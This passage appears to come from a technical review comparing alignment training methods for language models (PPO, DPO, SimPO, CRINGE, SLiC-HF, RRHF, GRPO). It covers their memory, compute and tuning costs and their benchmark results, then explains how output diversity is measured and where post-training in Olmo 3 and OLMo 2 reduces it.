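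Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 pairs. They report that ACPO reversed the decline in the preferred answers' rewards and generally beat DPO, IPO and SimPO on tests of hallucination and general ability. The training pairs are proprietary, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment exactly. ACPO's push fades as the preferred answer's lead grows, while CRINGE's fades as the bad text becomes rarer.

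## What the methods cost and how well they perform

Shen and colleagues objected to the resources needed to train a toxic model. CRINGE, SLiC-HF and RRHF skip that step but need resources elsewhere, and a method that uses less of one resource may use more of another. The table shows where each method uses resources, based on the sample-and-rank version of SLiC-HF and the version of RRHF with fixed candidates.

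| | PPO | CRINGE | SLiC-HF | RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in memory during training | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| When the model samples answers | At every step | Between rounds | Before training | Before training |
| What scores them | Reward model | Classifier | Ranking model | Reward model |
| Answers processed together for one prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 and a reference text | Usually 6 |
| Human labels | Comparisons | Good or bad | Comparisons | Comparisons |

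Replacing PPO doesn't by itself reduce the need for human labels. PPO's reward model, SLiC-HF's ranking model and the reward model in RRHF's main experiments are all trained on human comparisons. Zhao and colleagues saved money on SLiC-HF by reusing OpenAI's comparisons. CRINGE's labels can be cheaper to collect, because a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down is enough. Adolphs and colleagues point out that Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot gathered feedback this way.

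### Four models or one

Zhao and colleagues also compared the memory use of SLiC-HF and OpenAI's PPO system. The PPO system used four models of the same size and updated two of them, the policy and the value model, at each step. SLiC-HF holds and updates only one model, so its weights need a quarter of the memory.

For a model with 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, that means 14 GB of weights instead of 56 GB. Training also needs memory for each weight's gradient, running averages of past gradients and often a more precise copy of the weight. In a common set-up, each weight being trained takes 16 bytes in all, compared with two in a frozen model.

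| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Weights only | With gradients and optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 56 GB | 252 GB |
| DPO | 1 | 1 | 28 GB | 126 GB |
| CRINGE, SLiC-HF or RRHF | 1 | 0 | 14 GB | 112 GB |

On this fuller count, PPO needs a little over twice as much memory as the one-model methods, not four times as much. Two 80 GB graphics processors (GPUs) could hold everything in the last two rows, whereas PPO would need four.

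The saving compared with DPO is much smaller. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that DPO's reference model doubles memory use, but it doubles only the memory used for weights. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. SimPO, which has no reference model, used about 10 per cent less memory than standard DPO and took roughly 20 per cent less time. The table gives a similar estimate of the memory saving, 14 GB out of 126. Developers using DPO could avoid even this overhead by computing the reference likelihoods once and then unloading the reference model, because neither the model nor the training pairs change. Meng and colleagues note that this is not standard practice.

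### Six answers instead of one

RRHF loses some of its memory savings because its ranking loss compares all the answers to a prompt, so the model normally processes them together. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this increases GPU usage per prompt compared with PPO. Even with 80 GB GPUs, they gave each GPU only one prompt at a time and added up the gradients over eight steps to get a batch of 64.

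The extra memory holds intermediate results needed to compute the gradients. These could plausibly take 4 MB per token for a 7-billion-parameter model without memory-saving techniques. At that rate, a prompt and answer totaling 200 tokens need 0.8 GB, and six such pairs need 4.8 GB. The additional 4 GB is much less than the 42 GB that RRHF saves on weights.

With 2,000 tokens, the intermediate results take up 8 GB for one answer and 48 GB for six. The extra 40 GB nearly cancels the memory saved on weights, though PPO would still need optimiser memory for its value model. Developers can recompute the intermediate results instead of storing them, but this slows training. Yuan and colleagues did not have this problem because they cut their texts to 192 tokens, but developers training a model to write long chains of reasoning would.

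### Sampling and scoring

Zhao and colleagues report that SLiC-HF needed about 800,000 sampled summaries and PPO needed 1 million. Their description implies a smaller difference, because eight summaries for each of 123,169 posts comes to about 985,000 for SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF's main advantage is that it samples all its summaries from one fixed model before training, so the work can run in parallel on as many machines as the developer has. It can also process each post once and reuse the result for all eight summaries. PPO updated its model after every batch of 512 summaries, so training had to wait for new ones nearly 2,000 times. Zhao and colleagues did not time the two methods, so SLiC-HF's speed advantage is inferred from their designs.

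Their memory figure also leaves out the ranking model, which had 11 billion parameters to the language model's 770 million. They tried smaller ranking models, but these did not train reliably. With seven matches per post, the ranking model had to compare about 860,000 pairs. Training a model on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so reading a token with the ranking model took nearly five times as much computation as training the language model on one. If a developer has to train the ranking model too, that step determines the project's peak memory use. The direct version of SLiC-HF does not use a ranking model, so it avoids this extra computation and memory.

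RRHF's compute use is easier to check because Yuan and colleagues reported times on eight A100 GPUs. The hours are from their paper, except for the three-round figure, which assumes each round takes as long as the first.

| Version of RRHF | Sampling | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed candidates, one round | 4–6 hours | 4–6 hours | 8–12 hours |
| Fixed candidates, three rounds | 12–18 hours | 12–18 hours | 24–36 hours |
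| On-policy | Included in training | About 30 hours | About 30 hours |

On-policy training took about three times as long as a single round, partly because the software kept switching between generating answers and training on them. Repeated rounds lose most of the time saved by training for a single round, and the third round raised reward only slightly. Yuan and colleagues describe on-policy RRHF as slower than PPO too, but they don't report PPO's training time, so it is unknown how much time ordinary RRHF saves over PPO.

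CRINGE has a similar trade-off. Its loss adds almost no compute to a training step, because the model has already computed the logits that supply the rival tokens. In the repeated version, each further round adds sampling, labelling and another full round of training. The extra rounds were worthwhile on the safety task but not on the FITS conversations.

### Tuning

Each extra setting in a loss means more trial runs, and those can use more compute than the final run. Meng and colleagues tuned every method they compared, trying four learning rates (the size of each training step) per method. The table shows how many runs would be needed to test every combination of the values they considered.

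| Method | Settings besides the learning rate | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 values of β | 12 |
| RRHF | 4 weights for the SFT term | 16 |
| SimPO | 2 values of β and 6 margins | 48 |
| SLiC-HF | 4 weights for the SFT term and 4 margins | 64 |

SLiC-HF saves memory but has the most combinations of settings to test. RePO, a 2025 method that combines SimPO's average with a hinge loss, requires setting only a margin. Wu and colleagues found that RePO with a fixed margin of 0.5 performed about as well as SimPO on three model families.

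PPO is harder to tune, and poor settings can sharply reduce performance. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 34-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, Meta's coding model, to solve programming problems. After SFT, it solved 38.6 per cent of the easiest problems within five attempts. PPO with a small batch cut this to 18.0 per cent. Rescaling the training signal within each batch restored it to 38.1 per cent, larger batches raised it to 42.3, and slowly updating the reference model raised it to 44.4. In dialogue, the same three changes together raised the reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, so a chatbot developer might not notice that the PPO settings were poor.

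### SLiC-HF and RRHF against later methods

Meng and colleagues ran the most extensive comparison that includes both older losses. They started from two kinds of model. The "base" models had only been through SFT on public conversations before being trained on existing preference pairs. The "instruct" models were finished chatbots from Meta and Mistral. Each instruct model generated five answers to every prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a training pair. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. In the last column, a stronger reward model picked the pairs.

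| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Llama 3 8B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, instruct, stronger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 6.2% | 17.1% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 10.8% | 25.3% | 31.3% | 37.9% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 12.1% | 24.1% | 26.9% | 33.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 18.2% | 26.8% | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 22.0% | 32.1% | 44.7% | 53.7% |

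RRHF and SLiC-HF improved on the starting model every time but scored below DPO. The gap was small on the Mistral instruct model, where both methods beat DPO on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. On the Llama instruct model, the gap was 9 to 14 points. The paper reports two conflicting sets of results for the Llama base model, apparently because some rows in the main table are mislabeled. The table above uses the more detailed set, but RRHF and SLiC-HF are well behind DPO in both sets.

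A stronger reward model helped about as much as a better loss. It raised every method's score in the table by 6 to 9 points, while switching from RRHF to DPO with the original reward model gained 9. A developer with a limited budget may therefore benefit from spending it on a better reward model.

This test compared the losses, not the complete methods. RRHF trained on pairs, although it was designed for longer lists from several sources. Later papers also reuse these results. Wu and colleagues report the same SLiC-HF scores for Mistral and Llama, so only their Gemma 2 result, where SLiC-HF again trailed DPO, adds new evidence. SLiC-HF beat DPO on Mistral in their paper because their DPO model scored 20.3 per cent, compared with 26.8 per cent in this test.

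Mathematics reverses the ranking. The next table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Method | Mistral 7B, base | Llama 3 8B, base | Mistral 7B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, instruct | Llama 3 8B, instruct, stronger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.1 | 46.3 | 40.5 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| RRHF | 4.8 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 66.1 | 58.7 |
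| SLiC-HF | 33.7 | 48.8 | 39.7 | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 38.7 | 40.3 | 49.8 | 54.5 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 50.7 | 55.7 |

SLiC-HF never fell more than about 2 points below the starting model, while DPO and SimPO lost up to 19. RRHF also lost less than DPO in three of the five columns, but it collapsed on the Mistral base model for reasons Meng and colleagues did not establish.

The SFT term probably explains much of both results. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO, its GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4 per cent, not far above RRHF's 37.9. The term keeps the model close to good text, which preserves its mathematical ability but limits how far it can move towards the answers the judge prefers.

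Averaging a response's log-probability over its length also improves results. Without this averaging, SimPO's win rate on the Mistral base model fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent, close to SLiC-HF's 10.9. SLiC-HF uses the sum instead of the average and includes an SFT term, both of which hurt it on the chat benchmark. RRHF averages over length but has the SFT term and no margin. Removing SimPO's margin lowered its win rate to 16.8 per cent.

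Xu and colleagues found an even weaker result for RRHF. They trained Llama 2 7B on the Helpful and Harmless data and scored it with a reward model not used in training. RRHF scored 0.523, PRO 0.529, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718, compared with 0.532 for SFT alone, so neither RRHF nor PRO improved on SFT. This is hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' experiments, where RRHF and PPO nearly tied. Better PPO settings could explain part of the difference, and so could the candidate responses, since RRHF depends heavily on them.

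Koh's Stanford course project, *Comparative Analysis of Preference-Informed Alignment Techniques for Language Model Alignment*, offers weaker evidence on SLiC-HF. Koh trained Mistral 7B on the same kind of Reddit summaries that Zhao and colleagues used. GPT-4 preferred SLiC's summaries to the dataset's preferred ones 23.9 per cent of the time, against 20.7 per cent for SFT and 53.8 per cent for DPO. The test set had only 128 examples, but the gap between SLiC and DPO is too large to be chance. However, Koh used one learning rate for every method and suggests that SLiC might do better with other settings, so the result may mostly show how badly SLiC performs without tuning.

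### Does the saving still matter?

In 2024, researchers at DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no value model, so the four-model version of PPO is no longer the obvious comparison. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO uses their average score as the expected score. Suppose one of four answers is correct and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores, then makes the correct answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

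RRHF had already dropped the value model for a similar reason, because it compares each answer with others to the same prompt. GRPO does the same in reinforcement learning, and it also needs several answers per prompt. In the 7-billion-parameter example, GRPO with a reward model and a reference model needs 140 GB of memory, compared with PPO's 252 GB. If a program checks the answers and the developer leaves out the KL penalty, GRPO needs only 112 GB, the same as RRHF. Many systems keep another copy of the policy for fast sampling, which adds 14 GB.

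Faster software has also reduced the remaining cost, which is sampling during training. Modern systems generate many answers at once, and some continue sampling while the model trains. RRHF's times allow a rough estimate of the effect. If all the extra time in its 30-hour on-policy run went on sampling, and sampling became ten times faster, the run would take about 7 to 8 hours, compared with 4 to 7 for the version with fixed candidates. On-policy training would then cost at most about 1.5 times as much as training on fixed candidates, instead of about three times as much. Longer answers raise the cost again, and none of these papers reports timings of RRHF or SLiC-HF against a current GRPO system.

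Among methods that train on fixed pairs, using one model still saves about 10 per cent of memory and no longer means worse results. RePO needs no more models than SLiC-HF, and it beat DPO in all of Wu and colleagues' tests on AlpacaEval 2. Its better win rate and having only one setting to tune are stronger reasons to choose it than the small memory saving.

Avoiding reinforcement learning can save computation but worsen performance on difficult tasks. Xu and colleagues tested the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on competition programming, allowing it to write 1,000 programs for each problem and submit ten. It solved 15.2 per cent of the problems after SFT and 22.4 per cent after PPO. DPO on fixed pairs reduced this to zero, and the model often wrote meaningless code. Repeated rounds of DPO on the model's own programs reached only 3.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues did not try RRHF or SLiC-HF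 on this task. The SFT terms in those methods might have prevented such a collapse, but that alone would only have kept the model near 15.2 per cent, without the gain that PPO produced.

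## How much output diversity is lost, and how it is measured

Shen and colleagues criticized one toxic-model method for reducing output diversity, but researchers have since found less diverse outputs after many kinds of further training. How much diversity changes, and sometimes whether it falls or rises, depends on what they compare.

### How answers can differ

Suppose a model answers the question "What is 25 × 16?" four times:

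1. Double 25 four times to get 400.
2. Four doublings turn 25 into 400.
3. Add 250 and 150 to get 400.
4. Add 250 and 140 to get 390.

Answers 1 and 2 differ only in wording. Answers 1 and 3 reach the same result by different methods. Answers 3 and 4 look almost the same but contradict each other, so they differ in logical content. All four describe the same calculation, so they are close in meaning in the broad sense of topic. A fifth answer, "Use a calculator", would be further away.

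These are all differences between outputs for the same prompt. Outputs can also be varied or uniform across prompts. For example, a chatbot might open every reply with the same apology, even if its replies to any one prompt otherwise differ. On-policy RRHF showed this kind of uniformity when it added a stock sentence to its film reviews.

### Measuring wording

An n-gram is a run of $n$ words. The distinct-n score is the number of different n-grams in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. The table shows this score for two-word runs in three pairs of the answers above.

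| Pair | Main difference | Different runs / all runs | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Wording | 11 / 11 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | Method | 10 / 12 | 0.83 |
| 3 and 4 | Result | 9 / 12 | 0.75 |

The pair that differs only in wording gets the highest score. Self-BLEU also compares wording, measuring how much each answer overlaps with the others, so a lower score means more variety.

Long texts inevitably reuse words, which lowers distinct-n. Expectation-adjusted distinct (EAD) corrects for this. If a set contains $T$ n-grams, of which $U$ are different, and the vocabulary has $V$ entries, then

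$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left(1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right)}$$

The denominator is the average number of different entries in $T$ random draws from the vocabulary. Ten draws from a vocabulary of ten would give about 6.5 different entries, so a text with five scores 0.77.

Averages of this kind can hide a lot of copying between texts. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared 100 continuations of the same prompt from each of several models. Models trained with RLHF reused long phrases much more than models without it, even when the sampling settings gave both the same n-gram diversity. On average, a quarter of the RLHF texts shared a 25-gram, which is about a sentence. The texts varied mostly between these shared passages. *TokenRatio* (2026) found a similar problem with distinct-1 when comparing variants of DPO. One variant gave the most similar answers and had the lowest entropy,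 meaning that it concentrated its probability on the fewest next tokens, but it did not stand out as clearly on distinct-1.

### Measuring meaning and logic

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For $K$ answers with vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$, the usual score is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

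$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A score near 0 means that the answers are nearly interchangeable in meaning, and a score near 1 means that they are unrelated.

Measuring logical diversity requires a classifier that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. The score is 1 minus the average value of P(implication) − P(contradiction). It is near 0 if the answers imply one another, near 1 if they are logically independent, and above 1 if they tend to conflict. Answers 3 and 4 should score close to 2, although their embedding distance would be small.

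The Vendi score converts similarities into an effective number of different answers. It arranges the cosines in a square table, divides them by $K$ and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to one and indicate how the answers divide into separate groups. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Four unrelated answers score 4. Two pairs of identical answers, where the pairs are unrelated to each other, have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 and score 2. Three identical answers and one unrelated answer have eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and score 1.75.

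Embeddings can also be used to compare diversity within and across prompts. *ORPO* (2024) introduced a method that, like SLiC-HF, combines SFT with a comparison of preferred and rejected answers and needs no reference model. The paper sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts. With Phi-2, answers to the same prompt were more alike after ORPO than after DPO (average similarity 0.89 versus 0.80), but answers to different prompts were less alike (0.52 versus 0.60). Llama 2 showed the same pattern, with a smaller gap within prompts.

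### Measuring the benefit of several attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent. The first has an even chance of solving each problem, so its pass@2 is 75 per cent if the attempts are independent. The second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, so a second attempt adds nothing and its pass@2 stays at 50 per cent.

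To estimate pass@k, researchers usually generate more than $k$ answers. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, the estimate is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. With 4 correct answers out of 16, pass@2 is 1 − 66/120, or 0.45. Accuracy raises pass@k as well as variety, so a model can improve on it while its solutions become more alike.

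### Phrasing and strategy

Sangmook Lee, Minbeom Kim and colleagues tested whether the usual diversity measures detect differences in method in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026). They took 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 mathematics problems and had two people judge each pair as following the same approach or different ones. Solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. The two judges agreed on 80 per cent of the pairs.

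Neither two-word runs nor embedding distance matched these labels reliably, for two reasons. First, correct solutions share much of their text whatever the approach, because they restate the problem, go through standard steps and present the answer in the same format. The median word overlap was 61 per cent. Second, light rewriting, such as changing $y = mx + b$ to $mx - y + b = 0$, was enough to push solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches.

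Sangmook Lee and colleagues then had GPT-5.2 group correct solutions by approach. Its judgements matched the human labels 85 per cent of the time. They used these groups to test five automatic measures, including two designed for mathematics. The measures could usually distinguish a set with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at distinguishing two approaches from three, or three from four.

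This weakness affects conclusions about training. The next table shows the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. It also shows pass@32 on a separate set of olympiad problems.

| Model | Approaches, before → after | Pass@32, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 2.30 → 1.79 | 60.3% → 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.96 → 1.76 | 66.5% → 71.7% |

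The models solved more problems within 32 attempts but used fewer approaches. With a version of the training that also rewarded varied wording, both models used only 1.52 approaches. The wording of their solutions became more varied during training, but 81 per cent of that gain came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

Embedding distance is more reliable for ordinary prose. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) reports results on a benchmark of sets written by people, each containing either five different continuations of a text or five paraphrases of a single continuation. The best cut-off on embedding distance separated varied sets from uniform ones with 83 to 90 per cent accuracy, depending on the task, compared with about 74 per cent for distinct n-grams. Embedding distance is therefore a reasonable measure for stories or advice, but a study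 of mathematical reasoning needs a measure based on the solution method.

### Direct evidence on CRINGE and SLiC's loss

The original papers on CRINGE, SLiC-HF and RRHF don't report a standard measure of how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Zhao and colleagues judged SLiC-HF mainly on preference and length. Yuan and colleagues noted that ordinary beam search produces similar candidates, but this concerns RRHF's training data, not its outputs. *Some things are more CRINGE than others* reports that CRINGE greatly reduced repeated three-word sequences, but only within a single text. Most of the variety that unlikelihood training added was also within a single text.

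In *Click*, Zheng, Ke and colleagues (2023) measured the diversity of CRINGE's outputs. They trained a 365-million-parameter chatbot on conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies, then sampled 25 replies to each test prompt and calculated distinct-2 and distinct-3 across those 25 replies.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic reply | Two-word runs | Three-word runs |
|---|---|---|---|
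| SFT on harmless replies | 45% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Unlikelihood training | 45% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| CRINGE | 44% | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| DExperts | 30% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GeDi | 19% | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Director | 16% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Click | 8% | 0.49 | 0.56 |

CRINGE's replies were slightly more varied than those of a model trained only on good examples (SFT). This is weak evidence against the complaint that training on negative examples reduces diversity. CRINGE lowered toxicity by only about one percentage point more than SFT, and a penalty with so little effect is unlikely to reduce diversity much. CRINGE lowered toxicity far more in its own paper, which used different prompts and counted toxicity differently. The table also omits the original chatbot, so we can't tell whether training as a whole made the replies less varied. GeDi and Director, which adjust token probabilities as the model writes,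 had the two lowest diversity scores.

Click's results are relevant to SLiC-HF because its loss has the same form, an SFT term plus a hinge loss. Click uses a margin of 20 and pairs of harmless and toxic replies sampled from the model itself. Unlike SLiC-HF, it matches each toxic reply with a harmless one that the model considers slightly less likely, but the diversity scores stayed the same when Zheng and colleagues matched the replies at random. In this test, a SLiC-like loss produced both the least toxic and the most varied replies.

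The result was different in a second experiment, in which GPT-2 Large had to continue negative prompts in a positive tone. Click succeeded 86 per cent of the time and SFT on positive text 44 per cent. Click's diversity score for two-word runs was 0.80, against 0.86 for SFT, and their scores for three-word runs were almost equal. Both experiments measured only diversity of wording, and both used models that were small by 2023 standards.

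RAFT may be the method most similar to RRHF whose output diversity has been measured. It fine-tunes a model on its own best-scoring samples, much like RRHF without the ranking loss. *Back to Basics* (2024) found that the variety of single words in RAFT's outputs was similar to that of several reinforcement-learning methods. Most other evidence on diversity comes from studies of PPO, DPO and newer kinds of reinforcement learning.

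### From RLHF to other alignment methods

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT with PPO-based RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), which became a model for later studies. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt. RLHF performed better on kinds of prompt that differed from its training data, but its outputs were less varied, both for a single prompt and across prompts.

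Later results mostly agree. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) found that RLHF reduced diversity in most of the settings it tested. *AdvisorQA* (2024) is an exception, finding that PPO models gave more varied answers to requests for personal advice than SFT or DPO models. Its explanation is that DPO raises the probability of particular answers in the dataset, while PPO can find other answers that the reward model scores highly. The PPO models were also less safe than the DPO models, so some of the extra variety may have been unwelcome.

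In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, an EACL student workshop paper, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) extended Kirk's approach to more methods. They started from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after SFT and compared it with PPO, DPO, ORPO, best-of-16 sampling and KTO, which needs only a good or bad label for each answer. They again sampled 16 answers per prompt and averaged embedding distance, a logical measure and EAD.

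On this combined score, the methods produced about equally diverse outputs. On embedding distance alone, every method except ORPO produced less varied outputs than SFT. Averaging the three measures can hide such a loss, because more varied wording can offset a narrower range of meaning. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the differences were small because they trained their models only on an instruction-following dataset.

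ORPO's SFT term makes it the tested method closest to SLiC-HF and RRHF, so its result matters most here. That term could explain why ORPO stayed near the SFT model's diversity. Janiak and colleagues found that its answers were also closest to the original model's in conciseness. But the ORPO paper found that answers to the same prompt varied less after ORPO than after DPO. The two studies used different models, data and settings, and neither isolated the effect of the SFT term, so they don't establish whether such a term preserves variety.

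### Where Olmo 3 loses its diversity

Comparisons that start from a fine-tuned model miss any diversity that SFT has already removed. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) could measure each stage separately because the developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, released checkpoints from every stage. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and contested questions, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

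The versions follow three routes from the same base model, which has had no training as an assistant:

- Think learns from about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning, all written by two other models. It then goes through DPO and reinforcement learning.
- Instruct starts from Think's SFT model and trains on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning steps. DPO and reinforcement learning follow.
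- RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The table shows how much embedding diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks. The scores cover only final answers, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning text before scoring.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
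|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of diversity on both of the longer routes, although it uses no negative or ranked examples. This is evidence against the view that training on bad answers is what makes a model uniform. DPO, which does use rejected answers, removed 4 points on the Think route and 23 on the Instruct route. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to Think having little variety left for DPO to remove. The abstract describes Think as losing more diversity overall, but by these averages it ended with slightly more diversity than Instruct.

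The paper attributes the different paths to the training data, especially Think's reliance on two similar teachers. This is plausible, though the comparison doesn't isolate the data's effect. Instruct's SFT started from a model that had already lost 62 per cent of its diversity. Further training restored some of it, leaving the 38 per cent loss shown in the table. DPO's effect also varied by task. For Instruct, it lowered diversity by 53 points on news summaries but raised it by 21 on school mathematics.

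RL-Zero's models also changed less in other ways, which makes their 93 per cent less impressive. The base model solved 56 per cent of the school mathematics problems at the first attempt, the six RL-Zero models solved between 50 and 61 per cent, and Think solved 93 per cent. However, one RL-Zero model improved greatly without losing overall diversity. After longer training on code, it solved 67 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, up from 2 per cent, and its programs as a whole were slightly more varied than the base model's.

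The next table compares diversity of meaning and diversity of wording on four tasks. The Vendi score measures meaning, as the effective number of different answers among 16, and EAD measures wording.

| Task | Vendi: base, Think, Instruct | EAD: base, Think, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 6.9, 2.6, 2.6 | 0.23, 0.80, 0.79 |
| Contested questions | 4.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 0.24, 0.74, 0.70 |
| News summaries | 3.2, 1.6, 1.5 | 0.37, 0.59, 0.50 |
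| School mathematics | 2.1, 1.3, 1.5 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.36 |

On the first three tasks, the trained models used more varied words to express a narrower range of content. A study that measured only n-grams would have reported a gain in diversity, some of which may come from the trained models repeating themselves less within each text.

Sampling settings don't explain the collapse. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 for every model. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a lower value makes the model choose likely tokens more often. The base model's embedding diversity was 0.32 at that temperature and 0.37 at its recommended settings, which include a temperature of 1.0. This difference is small compared with the 62 per cent loss.

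They also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of diversity, by making the Think models answer directly. They conclude that this did not restore diversity on any task, but their figures show that it did for summaries. Without reasoning, the final Think model's summaries of Reddit posts became twice as varied, with embedding distance rising from 0.16 to 0.32, and its news summaries became more than twice as varied. The summaries also became much worse. The share of Reddit summaries that a language model judged better than the reference fell from 38 to 13 per cent. On most other tasks, diversity stayed almost the same.

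### Removed errors and real narrowing

A single diversity score falls whether the answers that training removes are useful or not. In the opening example, nothing of value is lost if the model stops writing answer 4, "Add 250 and 140 to get 390", but if it also stops writing answer 3, it loses a correct method.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks whose answers a program can check. They measured embedding diversity over all 16 answers and again over only the correct ones. Any fall among the correct answers is real narrowing, and the rest comes from fewer errors. The table shows the results for the final Instruct model. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers.

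| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| School mathematics | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
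| Programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The paper's summary gives 83 per cent for following instructions, 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics and less than 10 per cent for HumanEval. It also gives 38 per cent for MBPP, which looks like a mistake, because 38 per cent is the share that comes from removing errors.

On HumanEval, nearly all of the lost variety consisted of broken programs, while on the other tasks most of it was variety among correct answers. These shares are rough because the calculation only includes problems with at least two correct answers. The base model met that requirement on fewer problems, probably the easier ones, so the two models are compared on different sets of problems.

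Embedding distance may also miss differences in method, as it did in the mathematics study, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of programs' code. Diversity narrowed by this measure too. On MBPP, the structural distance between correct programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

CRINGE and the ranking methods are meant to make some answers rare, so some loss of variety means that they are working. A lower diversity score counts against them only if the acceptable answers have also become more alike. The detoxification studies described earlier scored toxic and harmless continuations together, so we can't tell from their results whether the harmless ones became more alike.

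### A second look at OLMo 2

Khoriaty and colleagues traced the same stages in OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family, using a different kind of measure. A separate language model reads ten answers to a prompt one after another. If the answers resemble each other, the tenth is easy to predict from the first nine. The score is the remaining surprise per byte of text, multiplied by a term that lowers it if the answers are implausible on their own. Without that term, random characters would score as highly diverse.

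| Stage | 150 general prompts | 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

Diversity fell at every stage on both sets of prompts. SFT again accounted for most of the loss, and reinforcement learning for very little. The paper calls the drop from SFT to DPO statistically significant on both sets, but its table gives a p-value of 1.0 for the general prompts, which would mean no evidence of a drop. That value is probably an error, because a drop of the reported size and consistency across 150 prompts would normally be highly significant.

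This new measure was less accurate than embedding distance in the benchmark with human-written answers, but it is useful because it reached a similar result by a different method. Khoriaty and colleagues also report that embedding distance and EAD showed the same loss in OLMo 2. EAD often rose in Olmo 3, but the OLMo 2 result shows that diversity of wording and diversity of meaning don't always change in opposite directions.

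### When variety should fall

A developer who trains a model to name the capital of Australia wants it to answer "Canberra" every time, though the wording can vary. Developers also want models to refuse unsafe requests every time, even though a model that sometimes complies has more varied outputs.

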